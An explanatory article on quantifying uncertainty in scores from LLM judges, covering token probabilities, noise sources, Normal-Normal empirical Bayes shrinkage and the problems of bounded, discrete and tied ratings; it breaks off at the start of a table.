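# Uncertainty in LLM judge scores that are discrete, bounded or heavy-tailed

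## What does an LLM judge's score consist of, and what is uncertain about it?

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares pieces of text, usually another model's answers. Developers use these judges to rank competing systems, fill public leaderboards and train further models, because human grading is slow and expensive. A typical judge receives a question, an answer and a grading instruction (the prompt), and returns a number without an error bar, such as 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, a study of judges that grade answers about images, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) point out that a 4 out of 5 may reflect either confidence or considerable doubt, and a user who sees only the score cannot tell which.

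### From logits to a rating

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a digit. Before each token it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits have no upper or lower limit. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

p(k) = e^z(k) / Σ e^z(j)

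The probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" at the position where the grade belongs form a distribution over the possible ratings. If the tokens' logits are 0, 1.39, 2.71, 3.91 and 3.40, softmax gives probabilities of 0.01, 0.04, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.30.

Software can turn this distribution into a single grade in several ways. It can draw a token at random, in which case the judge writes 4 half the time and 5 in three runs out of ten. It can take the most probable rating, the mode, which is 4. Or it can weight each rating by its probability and add up, which gives the mean:

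1 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.04

The standard deviation, a measure of how far the ratings typically lie from that mean, is about 0.84.

A whole-number grade discards most of the information in the judge's probability distribution over scores. If a judge gives the scores 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.05, the mode is 4 but the mean is 3.30. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that two answers with different distributions can receive the same discrete score, and that the mean can still separate them. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the mean also tends to order answers better than the mode.

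Some probability falls on tokens that are not ratings. *TrustJudge* therefore rescales the probabilities of the rating tokens so that they sum to 1. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) also merges tokens with the same meaning, such as "two" and "2".

The 0.84 is only the spread of the next token, given everything the model has already written, and not the judge's margin of error. Many judges write out their reasoning before the grade, which narrows this spread. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that when GPT-4o graded single answers from a standard test set, the average standard deviation (on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1) was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Another run might produce different reasoning and a different grade, so the remaining spread probably understates the variation between runs. A narrow distribution also doesn't mean the grade is correct. In tests by Kumar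 and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 99% of the probability on one rating in 83% of cases, yet it matched the human rating exactly in only 32%.

Users often cannot see the token probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists what companies disclosed for models released up to March 2026. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities, and Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations and for at most five tokens, which is too few to cover a ten-point scale. GPT-4o returned twenty. *VERDI* (2026) adds that users of GPT-5.4 have to switch reasoning off to get them.

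When the probabilities are unavailable, the usual way to estimate them is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), which collected models' own answers on a 1–5 scale, drew ten samples per question in such cases. Ten samples give a coarse estimate, so a rating with a probability of 0.04 is missing from about two-thirds of batches.

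### Kinds of score

A judge can produce outputs other than ratings. Whether a score is bounded above and below and whether it is discrete largely determine which statistical models can describe it.

| Kind of score | Possible values | Bounded? | Discrete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit or log-odds | any number | no | no |
| Reward-model score | any number | no | no |
| Probability of a verdict | 0 to 1 | yes | no |
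| Written confidence | 0 to 100 | yes | yes |
| Rating | for example 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | yes | yes |
| Probability-weighted mean rating | anything between the ends of the scale | yes | no |
| Average of several ratings | between the ends of the scale | yes | yes, in smaller steps |
| Pairwise choice | A, B or tie | yes | yes |

A reward model is a language model adapted to output one number instead of text, often through a small extra layer at the end (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an answer with reward r₁ beats one with reward r₂ is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 3 and 1 give 0.88, as do rewards of 103 and 101. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1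 Models* (2026) therefore warns that the absolute value of a reward has no built-in meaning as a probability.

When the prompt asks for a verdict such as yes or no, the score can be a probability. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean yes and divides by the total for yes and no together. If the yes tokens total 0.72 and the no tokens 0.18, the score is 0.80. The written verdict keeps only one bit of this information, so it produces a great many ties. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), put a probability p back on an unbounded scale, so that 0.50 becomes 0, 0.80 becomes 1.39 and 0.99 becomes 4.60. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) does this with the probability that one of two answers wins. Below, "logit" refers to both log-odds and a model's raw outputs.

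Where a company hides the probabilities, the prompt can ask the judge to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Hsiao recommends this method for recent closed models. The scale allows 101 values, but judges have tended to use a few round numbers.

Scores are often averages because many tests grade several things. In MT-Bench, a widely used set of 80 two-turn conversations, the judge rates each turn from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of the two ratings. It can take 19 values, half a point apart. Averaging over more items makes the steps smaller, but the score stays within the original scale.

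In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and either picks the better one or declares a tie. *TrustJudge* codes the result as 1, −1 or 0.

### Three sources of uncertainty

Suppose a judge gives a system an average score of 4.04. That average could be misleading for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

One source of uncertainty is that a judge can give different verdicts on the same answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. About a third of the 29 questions never produced a dissenting verdict, while eight had dissent rates above 20% with each judge. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so verdicts on more ordinary pairs may vary less. Ratings also vary. In *Rating Roulette*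 (2025), the most reliable of the judges tested on MT-Bench gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

Rewording the prompt also adds variation. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on five wordings of each grading instruction, which human readers had rated as largely equivalent. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 across five runs with the same prompt. Across wordings, it fell to 0.24 in the paper's headline comparison and to an average of 0.40 in its breakdown by type of judge. Human raters given the same reworded instructions still reached 0.80.

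However, the 0.89 holds at a temperature close to zero, where temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of 0.7, the unchanged prompt produced only 0.39, so ordinary sampling can change the verdicts about as much as paraphrasing the prompt does.

Averaging repeated runs reduces the random variation in a score. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.84, the average of sixteen independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.21, because the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the mean of five sampled ratings correlated better with human grades than a single rating obtained without random sampling. But repeated runs of one prompt only give a better estimate of the average score for that prompt, so averaging out the effect of wording requires prompts that are worded differently.

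A limited number of test items is a separate source of uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a test with 100 true-or-false questions on which one system gets 50 right and another 52. Even if each system gives the same answers on every run, this lead is weak evidence that the second system is better. With a different 100 questions of the same sort, each count would typically shift by about 5, the square root of 100 × 0.5 × 0.5. Rerunning the same test would give the same counts, so only adding questions or comparing the two systems question by question can make the result more precise.

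LLM judges can also disagree systematically with human raters, and neither repetition nor more questions will remove that disagreement. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had the open model LLaMA-3-8B grade 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers. Those scores were on average 23 points higher than the verdict of nine human raters, who agreed with one another unusually closely. This is an extreme case, with a small judge and answers from a very weak model, but it shows that a judge's consistency is weak evidence of its accuracy.

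The same thing happens with simple right-or-wrong verdicts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes the share of answers that a judge will pass as

p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

where θ is the true share of correct answers, q₁ the chance that the judge passes a correct answer and q₀ the chance that it fails a wrong one. If 60% of the answers are correct, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, the judge passes 0.54 + 0.12, or 66%. A million more questions would only pin down the 66% more exactly. To get back to 60%, somebody has to label a sample of answers by hand and measure the judge's errors, which is the approach of *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

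How large are these components relative to one another? Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models grade each other's answers and split up the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. When one judge, drawn at random from the five, grades one answer to each of n questions, the variance of the average score is

(σ²_question + σ²_answer + σ²_residual) / n + σ²_judge

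The σ²_answer term captures how much the tested system's answers vary from one run to the next, and the σ²_judge term captures how much the judges differ in average leniency. For GPT-5.2 on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, the estimates come to (0.634 + 0.076 + 0.564) / 80 + 0.339, or about 0.016 + 0.339. The choice of judge accounts for more than 95% of the total, and using 800 questions would not reduce that term because it is not divided by n. The total also omits any error, relative to human raters, that all five judges share, because Zhu and colleagues measure each judge against the panel's average.

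### Ranges and orderings

People use a judge's scores for different purposes, and a method that works for one may fail for another. The rest of the subject divides into three tasks.

Someone who has to act on a single answer needs a range for that answer's score. The range may be meant to contain the grade a human would give, or the answer's latent score, which *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the stable signal or long-run expected score behind the noisy ones. For the LLaMA judge above, a range for the latent score would be very narrow and would usually miss the human grade.

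Someone reporting a whole system's performance needs a range for the average score. The limited set of questions adds uncertainty to this average, and the report should state which uncertainties the range includes. Fiedler does so, and notes that drawing conclusions about questions outside the test requires assuming that the tested ones are representative.

A leaderboard, or a program that picks the best of several answers, needs an ordering. Ranking means placing answers or systems in order of estimated quality, and a good ranking is one that comes close to the true order. It can be right when every individual score is wrong: add 23 points to all scores and the order stays the same. Kumar and colleagues saw something of the kind in their image judges. Ranges built to contain the human rating 90% of the time spanned about 3 of the 4 points between 1 and 5, even where the judges ordered answers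 comparatively well. (Comparatively, because the rank correlation with human ratings across their main benchmark was only 0.29 to 0.45.)

Coverage is the share of cases in which a range contains the true value. Calibration is the agreement between stated uncertainty and observed frequency, so a method for 95% ranges is calibrated if its coverage is 95%. A method can achieve high coverage by giving very wide ranges. One method that Kumar and colleagues tried gave the range 1 to 5 for every answer, which always contains the true value but provides no useful information about it.

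A quantile is the value at or below which a given share of a distribution lies. In the worked example, the 20% quantile is 3 because ratings of 1, 2 and 3 together hold 20% of the probability. A prior is a distribution that describes which latent scores are plausible before seeing an answer's score, and a posterior is that distribution updated with the score. A common 95% range for the latent score runs from the posterior's 2.5% quantile to its 97.5% quantile.

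## What is the Normal-Normal model, and why does it suit logits?

Computing a posterior for an answer's latent score takes two assumptions: how latent scores differ from answer to answer, and how an observed score varies around the latent one. The Normal-Normal model uses a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, for both. For answer i,

θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

xᵢ given θᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, σᵢ²)

Here θᵢ is the latent score, xᵢ is the observed score, and N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The latent scores in the group have mean μ and variance τ². The noise variance σᵢ² can differ between answers because rewording the prompt may barely change the judge's score for one answer but change it a lot for another. Zeng and colleagues estimate σᵢ² from perturbation samples, which are scores of the same answer under reworded prompts or slightly altered versions of the model.

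### From an observed score to a posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed score. Leaving out the subscripts, the posterior is proportional to

exp( −(θ − μ)² / 2τ² − (x − θ)² / 2σ² )

Expanding the squares and keeping only the terms that contain θ turns the exponent into

−½ (1/τ² + 1/σ²) θ² + (μ/τ² + x/σ²) θ

An exponent of this quadratic form always belongs to a normal distribution. The variance is 1 divided by the first bracket, and the mean is the second bracket divided by the first:

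posterior variance = τ²σ² / (τ² + σ²)

posterior mean = (τ²x + σ²μ) / (τ² + σ²)

The posterior mean is easier to interpret when written as μ + b(x − μ), where b = τ² / (τ² + σ²). The factor b is the fraction of the score's distance from the group average μ that remains in the estimate. It is close to 1 when the score is very precise, and 1/2 when the noise variance σ² equals τ². Statisticians call this pull toward the average shrinkage.

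Suppose that μ = 0 and τ² = 1, and that a judge scores two answers on an unbounded scale.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Noise variance σ² | 0.25 | 4 |
| Share kept, b | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Posterior mean | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 95% range for the latent score | 0.72 to 2.48 | −1.25 to 2.25 |
| Probability of being in the top 10% | 0.76 | 0.19 |

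B has the higher observed score, but A has the higher posterior mean. The last row uses a threshold of 1.28, where the top 10% of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 begins. A's posterior mean is 0.71 posterior standard deviations above that threshold, and B's is 0.87 below it. The r-value, a ranking score discussed in a later section, combines such probabilities for every possible top fraction.

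The order changes only because the two noise variances differ. If they were equal, the model would shrink both scores by the same factor and keep their order. A user who assumes one noise variance for all answers therefore gets new estimates and ranges but the same ranking.

B's case is an example of the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest of several noisy scores to overstate the true value behind it. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies this in randomized experiments, where companies adopt whichever option did best. If two answers have the same latent score and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the higher observed score exceeds the latent score by 0.56 on average. The posterior mean removes this bias when the model's assumptions hold, but picking the right option is a separate problem. In the paper's simulations with equally variable outcomes,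 choosing the highest uncorrected average lost the least, although that average was often a poor forecast of how the chosen option would perform.

### Learning the prior from the data

Nobody knows μ and τ² in advance, so empirical Bayes estimates them from the scores of many similar items and uses the estimates to set the prior for each item. Observed scores vary because the items' true scores differ and because each measurement is noisy, so their variance is τ² plus the average noise variance. If the scores of a thousand answers have a variance of 3 and the average noise variance is 2, τ² is about 1.

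The idea goes back to a result that surprised statisticians in the middle of the twentieth century. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein considered k scores with normal noise of the same known variance σ² and proposed replacing each score xᵢ with

(1 − (k − 2)σ² / Σxⱼ²) xᵢ

They proved that for three or more items this estimate has a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the latent scores are. In the 1970s, Bradley Efron and Carl Morris explained the formula as empirical Bayes. When μ = 0, the posterior mean multiplies each score by 1 − σ² / (τ² + σ²), and (k − 2) / Σxⱼ² is an unbiased estimate of the unknown part, 1 / (τ² + σ²). In their best-known example, they predicted the batting averages of 18 baseball players for the rest of a season from each player's first 45 times at bat. Shrinkage cut the total squared error by more than two-thirds. Because batting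 averages lie between 0 and 1, Efron and Morris first transformed them to make the normal model more suitable.

James and Stein's theorem does not require the latent scores to be normal. But it applies only to the total error over all items, so shrinkage can make the estimate for an unusual item worse. The theorem also does not guarantee the coverage of ranges or the order of the items.

When the noise variances differ, estimating the prior takes a little more work. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, give a full example, although their data are not judge scores. They tested new instructions for a mental-health chatbot on real users over eight rounds and measured how each version changed the share of users who returned the next day. The rounds produced m = 19 new versions, each with an estimated effect xᵢ and a standard error σᵢ. The calculation gives each version a weight wᵢ = 1/σᵢ²,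 finds the weighted average x̄, and computes the weighted spread Q = Σwᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)². If all versions had the same true effect, Q would average m − 1. Any excess suggests real differences, which the DerSimonian–Laird formula converts into a variance:

τ² = max(0, (Q − (m − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ))

Finally, μ is the weighted average of the effects, with weights 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²). If Q is below m − 1, the formula sets τ² to zero and every estimate equals μ.

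Zhu and colleagues obtained μ = 1.02% and τ = 1.88%. The average standard error was 3.05%, so noise was larger than the real differences and shrinkage was heavy. Three of the versions that won their rounds changed as follows:

| Round | Observed effect | Standard error | Share kept, b | Shrunken effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.53% | 3.07% | 0.27 | 2.53% |
| 1 | 5.91% | 5.00% | 0.12 | 1.63% |
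| 5 | 5.12% | 2.43% | 0.37 | 2.56% |

Round 5 moved from third place to first, though its lead over round 8 is negligible. Compounding the effects of all the winning versions gives a total gain of 29.4% with the observed effects and 13.2% with the shrunken ones. The 95% range for the shrunken total, 4.4% to 22.7%, treats the estimates of μ and τ² as exact. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the range somewhat too narrow, and the same problem affects any simple empirical Bayes range built from few items.

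For judge scores, the noise variance also needs estimating. With normal noise, the standard error of a variance computed from five scores is about 70% of the true variance, and with twenty scores it is still about a third. A judge that happens to give five similar scores will look more reliable than it is, and the model will shrink its score too little. If xᵢ is the average of several independent scores, the noise variance in the formulas is that of the average, not of a single score.

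### Why logits might be roughly normal

A normal distribution is symmetric and has no upper or lower limit, which at least fits the scale of logits. Noise that is symmetric and equally large everywhere in log-odds varies in size and is usually lopsided when converted to probabilities. For example, if the standard deviation is 1 in log-odds, one standard deviation either side of 0 spans probabilities from 0.27 to 0.73. Around log-odds of 4.60, which correspond to a probability of 0.99, it spans only 0.973 to 0.996 and extends further below 0.99 than above it. When the verdict is a choice between two tokens, the log-odds are the difference between their logits, so they are normal if the two logits are jointly normal.

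An unbounded scale makes a normal distribution possible but gives no reason to expect one. Zeng and colleagues offer two reasons to expect one, though they cautiously call the model an "analytic approximation".

One reason to expect approximately normal logits is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which states that, with enough data and under certain conditions, the posterior distribution of a model's parameters becomes approximately normal, almost regardless of the prior. Small changes in the parameters shift a logit almost in proportion, so the logit becomes approximately normal too. The same reasoning applies to bootstrap samples, which a developer produces by retraining the model many times on resampled or randomly reweighted data. To reduce the computation, Zeng and colleagues froze large image models and retrained only small added modules.

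The theorem's usual conditions include a fixed number of parameters, a growing amount of data and a single best setting of the parameters. Large neural networks fit these conditions badly because they have enormous numbers of parameters, and many different settings produce identical outputs, for instance when two hidden units swap places. The argument is probably more convincing for small added modules than for a whole language model.

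The other reason comes from the theory of very wide networks. Before training, developers set a network's weights to random numbers. Each unit in a wide layer then sums many small random contributions, and by the central limit theorem the total is approximately normal. The outputs for different inputs are also jointly normal, which makes the network's output a Gaussian process.

Language models complicate this argument because they use attention, a mechanism that weights earlier tokens by their similarity to the current one. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, prove that the output of a standard attention layer does not become normal even at infinite width. The output is normal for any fixed set of similarity scores, but the scores are random, so the overall distribution is a mixture of normals with different variances, which has heavier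 tails than a single normal distribution.

Earlier proofs reached a normal limit by changing the attention mechanism. Some assumed infinitely many attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism), though real models typically use 1 to 128 per layer. Others divided the similarity scores by the layer's width n instead of its square root. As Sakai and colleagues point out, this drives every similarity score to zero, so the layer stops comparing tokens. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) extends the Gaussian result to attention, but again divides by n.

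A more basic difficulty with applying either argument to a judge is that both describe how logits vary when the parameters change, through retraining or random initial weights. When a user rewords a prompt, only the input changes. When a user repeats an identical prompt and the judge writes no reasoning before its score, the logits are essentially the same each time, because randomness enters only when the software draws a token.

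The theory doesn't guarantee that log-odds from reworded prompts will be even roughly normally distributed. Suppose seven of ten wordings give log-odds close to 0, and the other three contain the word "strictly" and give log-odds close to −2. The scores form two clusters, and a normal distribution with the same mean would peak at −0.6, where there are no scores. A normal distribution is more plausible when the wordings differ in many ways that each have only a small effect.

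### What tests of normality have found

No published study appears to have directly tested whether a judge's logits are normally distributed across reworded prompts. Studies that paraphrase prompts, such as *JudgeSense* (2026), compare verdicts, which are weak evidence about the shape of the logit distribution.

The closest supporting evidence comes from image classifiers. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *ELODI*, trained 256 copies of a small network, ResNet-18, from different random starting points. For a given image, they measured the distance between the logits of randomly chosen copies and compared these distances with those expected if the logits were normally distributed. The two matched well, for this image and for others. They judged the match by eye and checked only one summary of the logits, and they conclude only that the logits "could indeed follow a normal distribution".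 They also used a standard training recipe because the length of training can affect the distribution. Research on privacy attacks relies on a similar pattern. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023) notes, citing earlier work, that converting a classifier's confidence to log-odds gives an approximately normal quantity.

A language model's distribution over the numbers it might write is far from normal. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) had a model estimate 2,096 correlations, each between −1 and 1, and used the token probabilities to get a distribution over possible answers for each. A statistical test rejected a normal shape for 2,095 of them, though it treated each distribution as a sample of 1,000 observations, an arbitrary number that affects how easily the test rejects. The result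 is still a reason to be wary of applying the Normal-Normal model to a judge's distribution over ratings, which is also discrete and bounded. It isn't evidence against normal logits, because the test examined the spread of answers within one distribution, not how a logit changes between prompts.

Averages over many tasks look more normal. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) examined the share of tasks that AI agents solved on the first attempt, in 12 setups with ten runs each. Eleven of the setups passed a standard test of normality, though with ten runs the test can detect only large departures. The central limit theorem implies that such averages should be roughly normal, whatever the distribution of the individual outcomes.

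The argument that judge logits are normally distributed under rewording is therefore based on analogy. Users who have the scores can check for normality by subtracting each answer's mean from its scores, dividing by its standard deviation, and comparing the pooled results with a normal curve.

### A judge model with normal noise in the log-odds

Researchers already fit models of this kind to judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, from October 2026, estimates how far to trust a panel's majority verdict on a single pair of answers. For pair i, judge j and judging condition c, it starts with the probability p that the judge gives to answer A and models the log-odds as

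ln(p / (1 − p)) = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ_c + κⱼ_c + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σⱼ²)

The latent score qᵢ is the panel's shared preference for answer A. The factor aⱼ is how strongly judge j responds to that preference, and bⱼ is the judge's general leaning toward A. A condition c, such as a swapped answer order or a stricter grading instruction, has an effect δ_c on the whole panel, and κⱼ_c is judge j's deviation from that effect. The residual ε covers everything else.

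The fitting procedure minimizes squared errors plus a penalty on large values of the parameters, which has the same effect as a normal prior. For a single judge with aⱼ = 1 and no change of conditions, the estimate of qᵢ from n observations is

Σ(log-odds − bⱼ) / (n + 1)

This is the Normal-Normal posterior mean with μ = 0 and τ² = σ². It equals half the observed value after one observation and 97% of the sample mean after thirty. Unlike the empirical Bayes model described above, the method sets the strength of the penalty in advance instead of estimating it from the data, and it uses a noise variance for each judge rather than for each answer.

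The study derives three warning signs from the fitted model: the panel's predicted preference is close to even, a judge's probability conflicts with what the other judges' answers predict, and the verdict is sensitive to the judging conditions. It converts each sign into a percentile and combines them into a risk score, without using human labels. The test data came from five benchmarks. Two of them lacked altered conditions, so the study used only the first two signs for those. The table shows how often the majority verdict was wrong across all test items and in the half with the lowest risk. The comparison column gives the best result from four other uncertainty measures, which are based on the judges' votes or probabilities.

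| Benchmark | Items | Judges | All verdicts wrong | Lowest-risk half wrong | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17,325 | 17 | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 6 | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU | 28,084 | 17 | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 419 | 5 | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| LLMEval² | 200 | 5 | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

The gains are consistent but modest, and each LLMEval² trial had only 40 test items. The risk score was more useful among items on which the same judges had voted the same way, where votes alone can't separate wrong verdicts from correct ones. For these items, it gave a wrong verdict a higher risk than a correct one 69% of the time, against 62% for the best comparison method and 50% for guessing. In one Chatbot Arena example, every judge preferred the answer that the human rater had rejected. The score flagged the item as risky,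 mainly because the judges' probabilities were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers.

These results support modelling judges on the log-odds scale, with separate effects for items, judges and conditions, but they provide little evidence about whether the noise is normal. The study reports no test of the residuals, and its risk score doesn't use the noise variances σⱼ², so the score could order the verdicts well even if the residuals were far from normal. A 95% range for qᵢ would depend much more directly on the shape of the noise.

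## What goes wrong when the scores are probabilities or ratings?

Zeng and colleagues apply the Normal-Normal model only to logits. In their image-classification experiments, they switched to a nonparametric method whenever the scores were probabilities, and they warn that a judge's scores may be discrete, heavy-tailed or otherwise far from normal. A normal model does little harm in the middle of a scale when there is little noise. It fails mostly near the ends, and good answers tend to score near the upper end.

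### Impossible values

Suppose a judge reports the probability that each answer is correct. The latent scores have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and one answer gets an observed score of 0.97. The share kept, b, is 0.0225 / 0.0325, or 0.69, which gives a posterior mean of 0.918 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.083. Because 1 is only 0.99 posterior standard deviations above that mean, about 16% of the posterior lies above 1, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. The 95% range runs from 0.755 to 1.081.

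A user could cut the range off at 1, but the estimate is also too high. Removing the 16% of the posterior above 1 and rescaling the rest lowers the posterior mean to 0.893, but the assumption about the noise is still wrong. For a latent score of 0.97, normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would put 38% of the observed scores above 1.

The problem also affects rankings. This prior places the top 5% of latent scores above 1.047, a threshold no answer can reach, yet the model gives this answer a 6% chance of being above it. If the latent scores averaged 0.5 and the answer scored 0.55, almost none of the posterior would lie outside the range from 0 to 1.

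### Noise that depends on the score

The Normal-Normal model assumes that an answer's noise variance is unrelated to its latent score. On a probability scale the two are linked, because noise that is constant in log-odds shrinks as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Converting log-odds to probabilities multiplies small noise by about p(1 − p), so a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds becomes about 0.125 at p = 0.5 and 0.015 at p = 0.97.

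Suppose a user applies the average of these two variances to every answer, with the same prior as before. The model then keeps 74% of each score's distance from the group average, when it should keep 59% for the answer at 0.5 and 99% for the answer at 0.97. It therefore shrinks the noisy score too little and the precise one too much, so the answer at 0.97 ends up at 0.926 instead of 0.968.

Estimating the noise separately for each answer creates a different problem, because scores that are too high by chance look more precise than scores that are too low. For example, an answer with latent log-odds of 2 has a probability of 0.88. If noise raises the score by one standard deviation, the observed probability is 0.92 and the formula gives a noise estimate of 0.035. If noise lowers the score by the same amount, the observed probability is 0.82 and the formula gives 0.075. The overstated score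 looks about twice as precise as the understated one, so the model corrects it less.

There is also a hard limit on how much bounded scores can vary. Any score x between a minimum and a maximum satisfies (max − x)(x − min) ≥ 0. Multiplying this out, averaging over the distribution of x and rearranging gives

σ² ≤ (max − mean)(mean − min)

For a given mean, the variance is largest when every score is at one end of the scale or the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, a mean of 4.8 allows a variance of at most 0.2 × 3.8 = 0.76, which is a standard deviation of 0.87. If the ratings are whole numbers, the standard deviation also has a minimum, which is 0.40 for this mean and occurs with 80% fives and 20% fours. Because the mean restricts the standard deviation to this range, the two cannot be modeled as independent properties of an answer.

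Real ratings get close enough to the ends of the scale for this to matter. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated answers known to be correct or incorrect, both with and without seeing the correct answer. The last column applies the limit to the mean ratings.

| Answers rated | Correct answer shown to the judge? | Mean rating (1–5) | Largest possible standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
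| Correct | no | 3.91 | 1.78 |
| Correct | yes | 4.90 | 0.62 |
| Incorrect | no | 2.32 | 1.88 |
| Incorrect | yes | 1.60 | 1.43 |

Showing the judges the correct answer more than doubled the gap between the two groups, from 1.59 to 3.30 points. It also lowered the maximum possible spread of the ratings for correct answers to about a third of its earlier value. Someone who saw only the drop in variability might conclude that the judges had become more consistent, when the scale had left them little room to differ.

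*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found the same link between level and spread in judges' scores for translations and summaries. For every judge compared, scores had a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation on reference texts than on the outputs of real systems. The paper attributes the narrow spread to a ceiling effect, where scores bunch up because they cannot go any higher. Some of the difference in spread may be real, since reference texts are probably more uniform in quality than system outputs.

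The mean of a bounded score limits its variance, which complicates any ranking method that penalizes variable scores. On a 1-to-5 scale, an answer with a mean rating of 4.9 can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.62, whereas an answer with a mean of 3 can have one as high as 2. The method may therefore reward the first answer twice, once for its high mean and again for the low variability that the scale imposes.

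### Identical ratings

Ratings often repeat exactly across runs, which continuous scores almost never do. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 5 in 80% of runs and a 4 in the rest, so the latent score is 4.8. The probability that five runs all produce a 5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%. When that happens, the sample variance is zero and b equals 1. The Normal-Normal model then doesn't shrink the score at all, so its estimate of the latent score is exactly 5, with a 95% range from 5 to 5.

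Among 1,000 answers like this one, about 330 would appear to have no measurement error. They would tie for first place, ahead of the other 670, even though all 1,000 have the same latent score. The DerSimonian–Laird calculation also fails, because weighting these items by 1/σ² means dividing by zero. Software can avoid this by setting a small minimum variance, but that arbitrary minimum then determines how far these scores shrink.

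Five identical ratings rule out little, since even a judge that gives a 5 in only 55% of runs will produce five in a row 5% of the time. More runs help. If a judge gives a 5 in 80% of runs, the chance of seeing only fives falls to 11% with ten runs and 1% with twenty.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistently LLM judges rate the same answer. Twelve models rated the preferred and rejected answers to 5,000 prompts from a public collection of training data, without a reference solution. Each model used a 1–5 scale and a 1–10 scale and gave ten ratings per answer at a temperature of 0.7. With the most stable judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, 70–80% of the ratings matched the most common rating for that answer. With Prometheus-v2 7B and Llama 8B, only 40–50% did. Of these four, Selene and Prometheus had been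 trained specifically as judges.

Perfectly repeatable ratings can also be wrong. The LLaMA judge described earlier gave consistent ratings that were far too high, and their sample variance would have been zero for nearly every answer.

### Clustering and ties

Girrbach and colleagues also found that the ratings clustered near the top. On the 1–10 scale, preferred answers often received more than 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Their explanation is that most answers look strong when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

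In one study, LLM judges were asked whether an answer was good, and the probability of "yes" was used as the score. Most scores were close to 0 or 1, so a normal distribution, which peaks in the middle, describes them badly. They also correlated less well with reference ratings than the judges' ratings on a ten-point scale did.

Ratings that cluster on a few values produce ties. The study compared the ratings with GPT-4's preference in each pair, counting ties first as disagreements and then as agreements. The difference between the two agreement rates is the share of pairs that tied. The table shows the results for four of the twelve judges, as percentages of pairs.

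| Judge | Scale | Same order as GPT-4 | Tie | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
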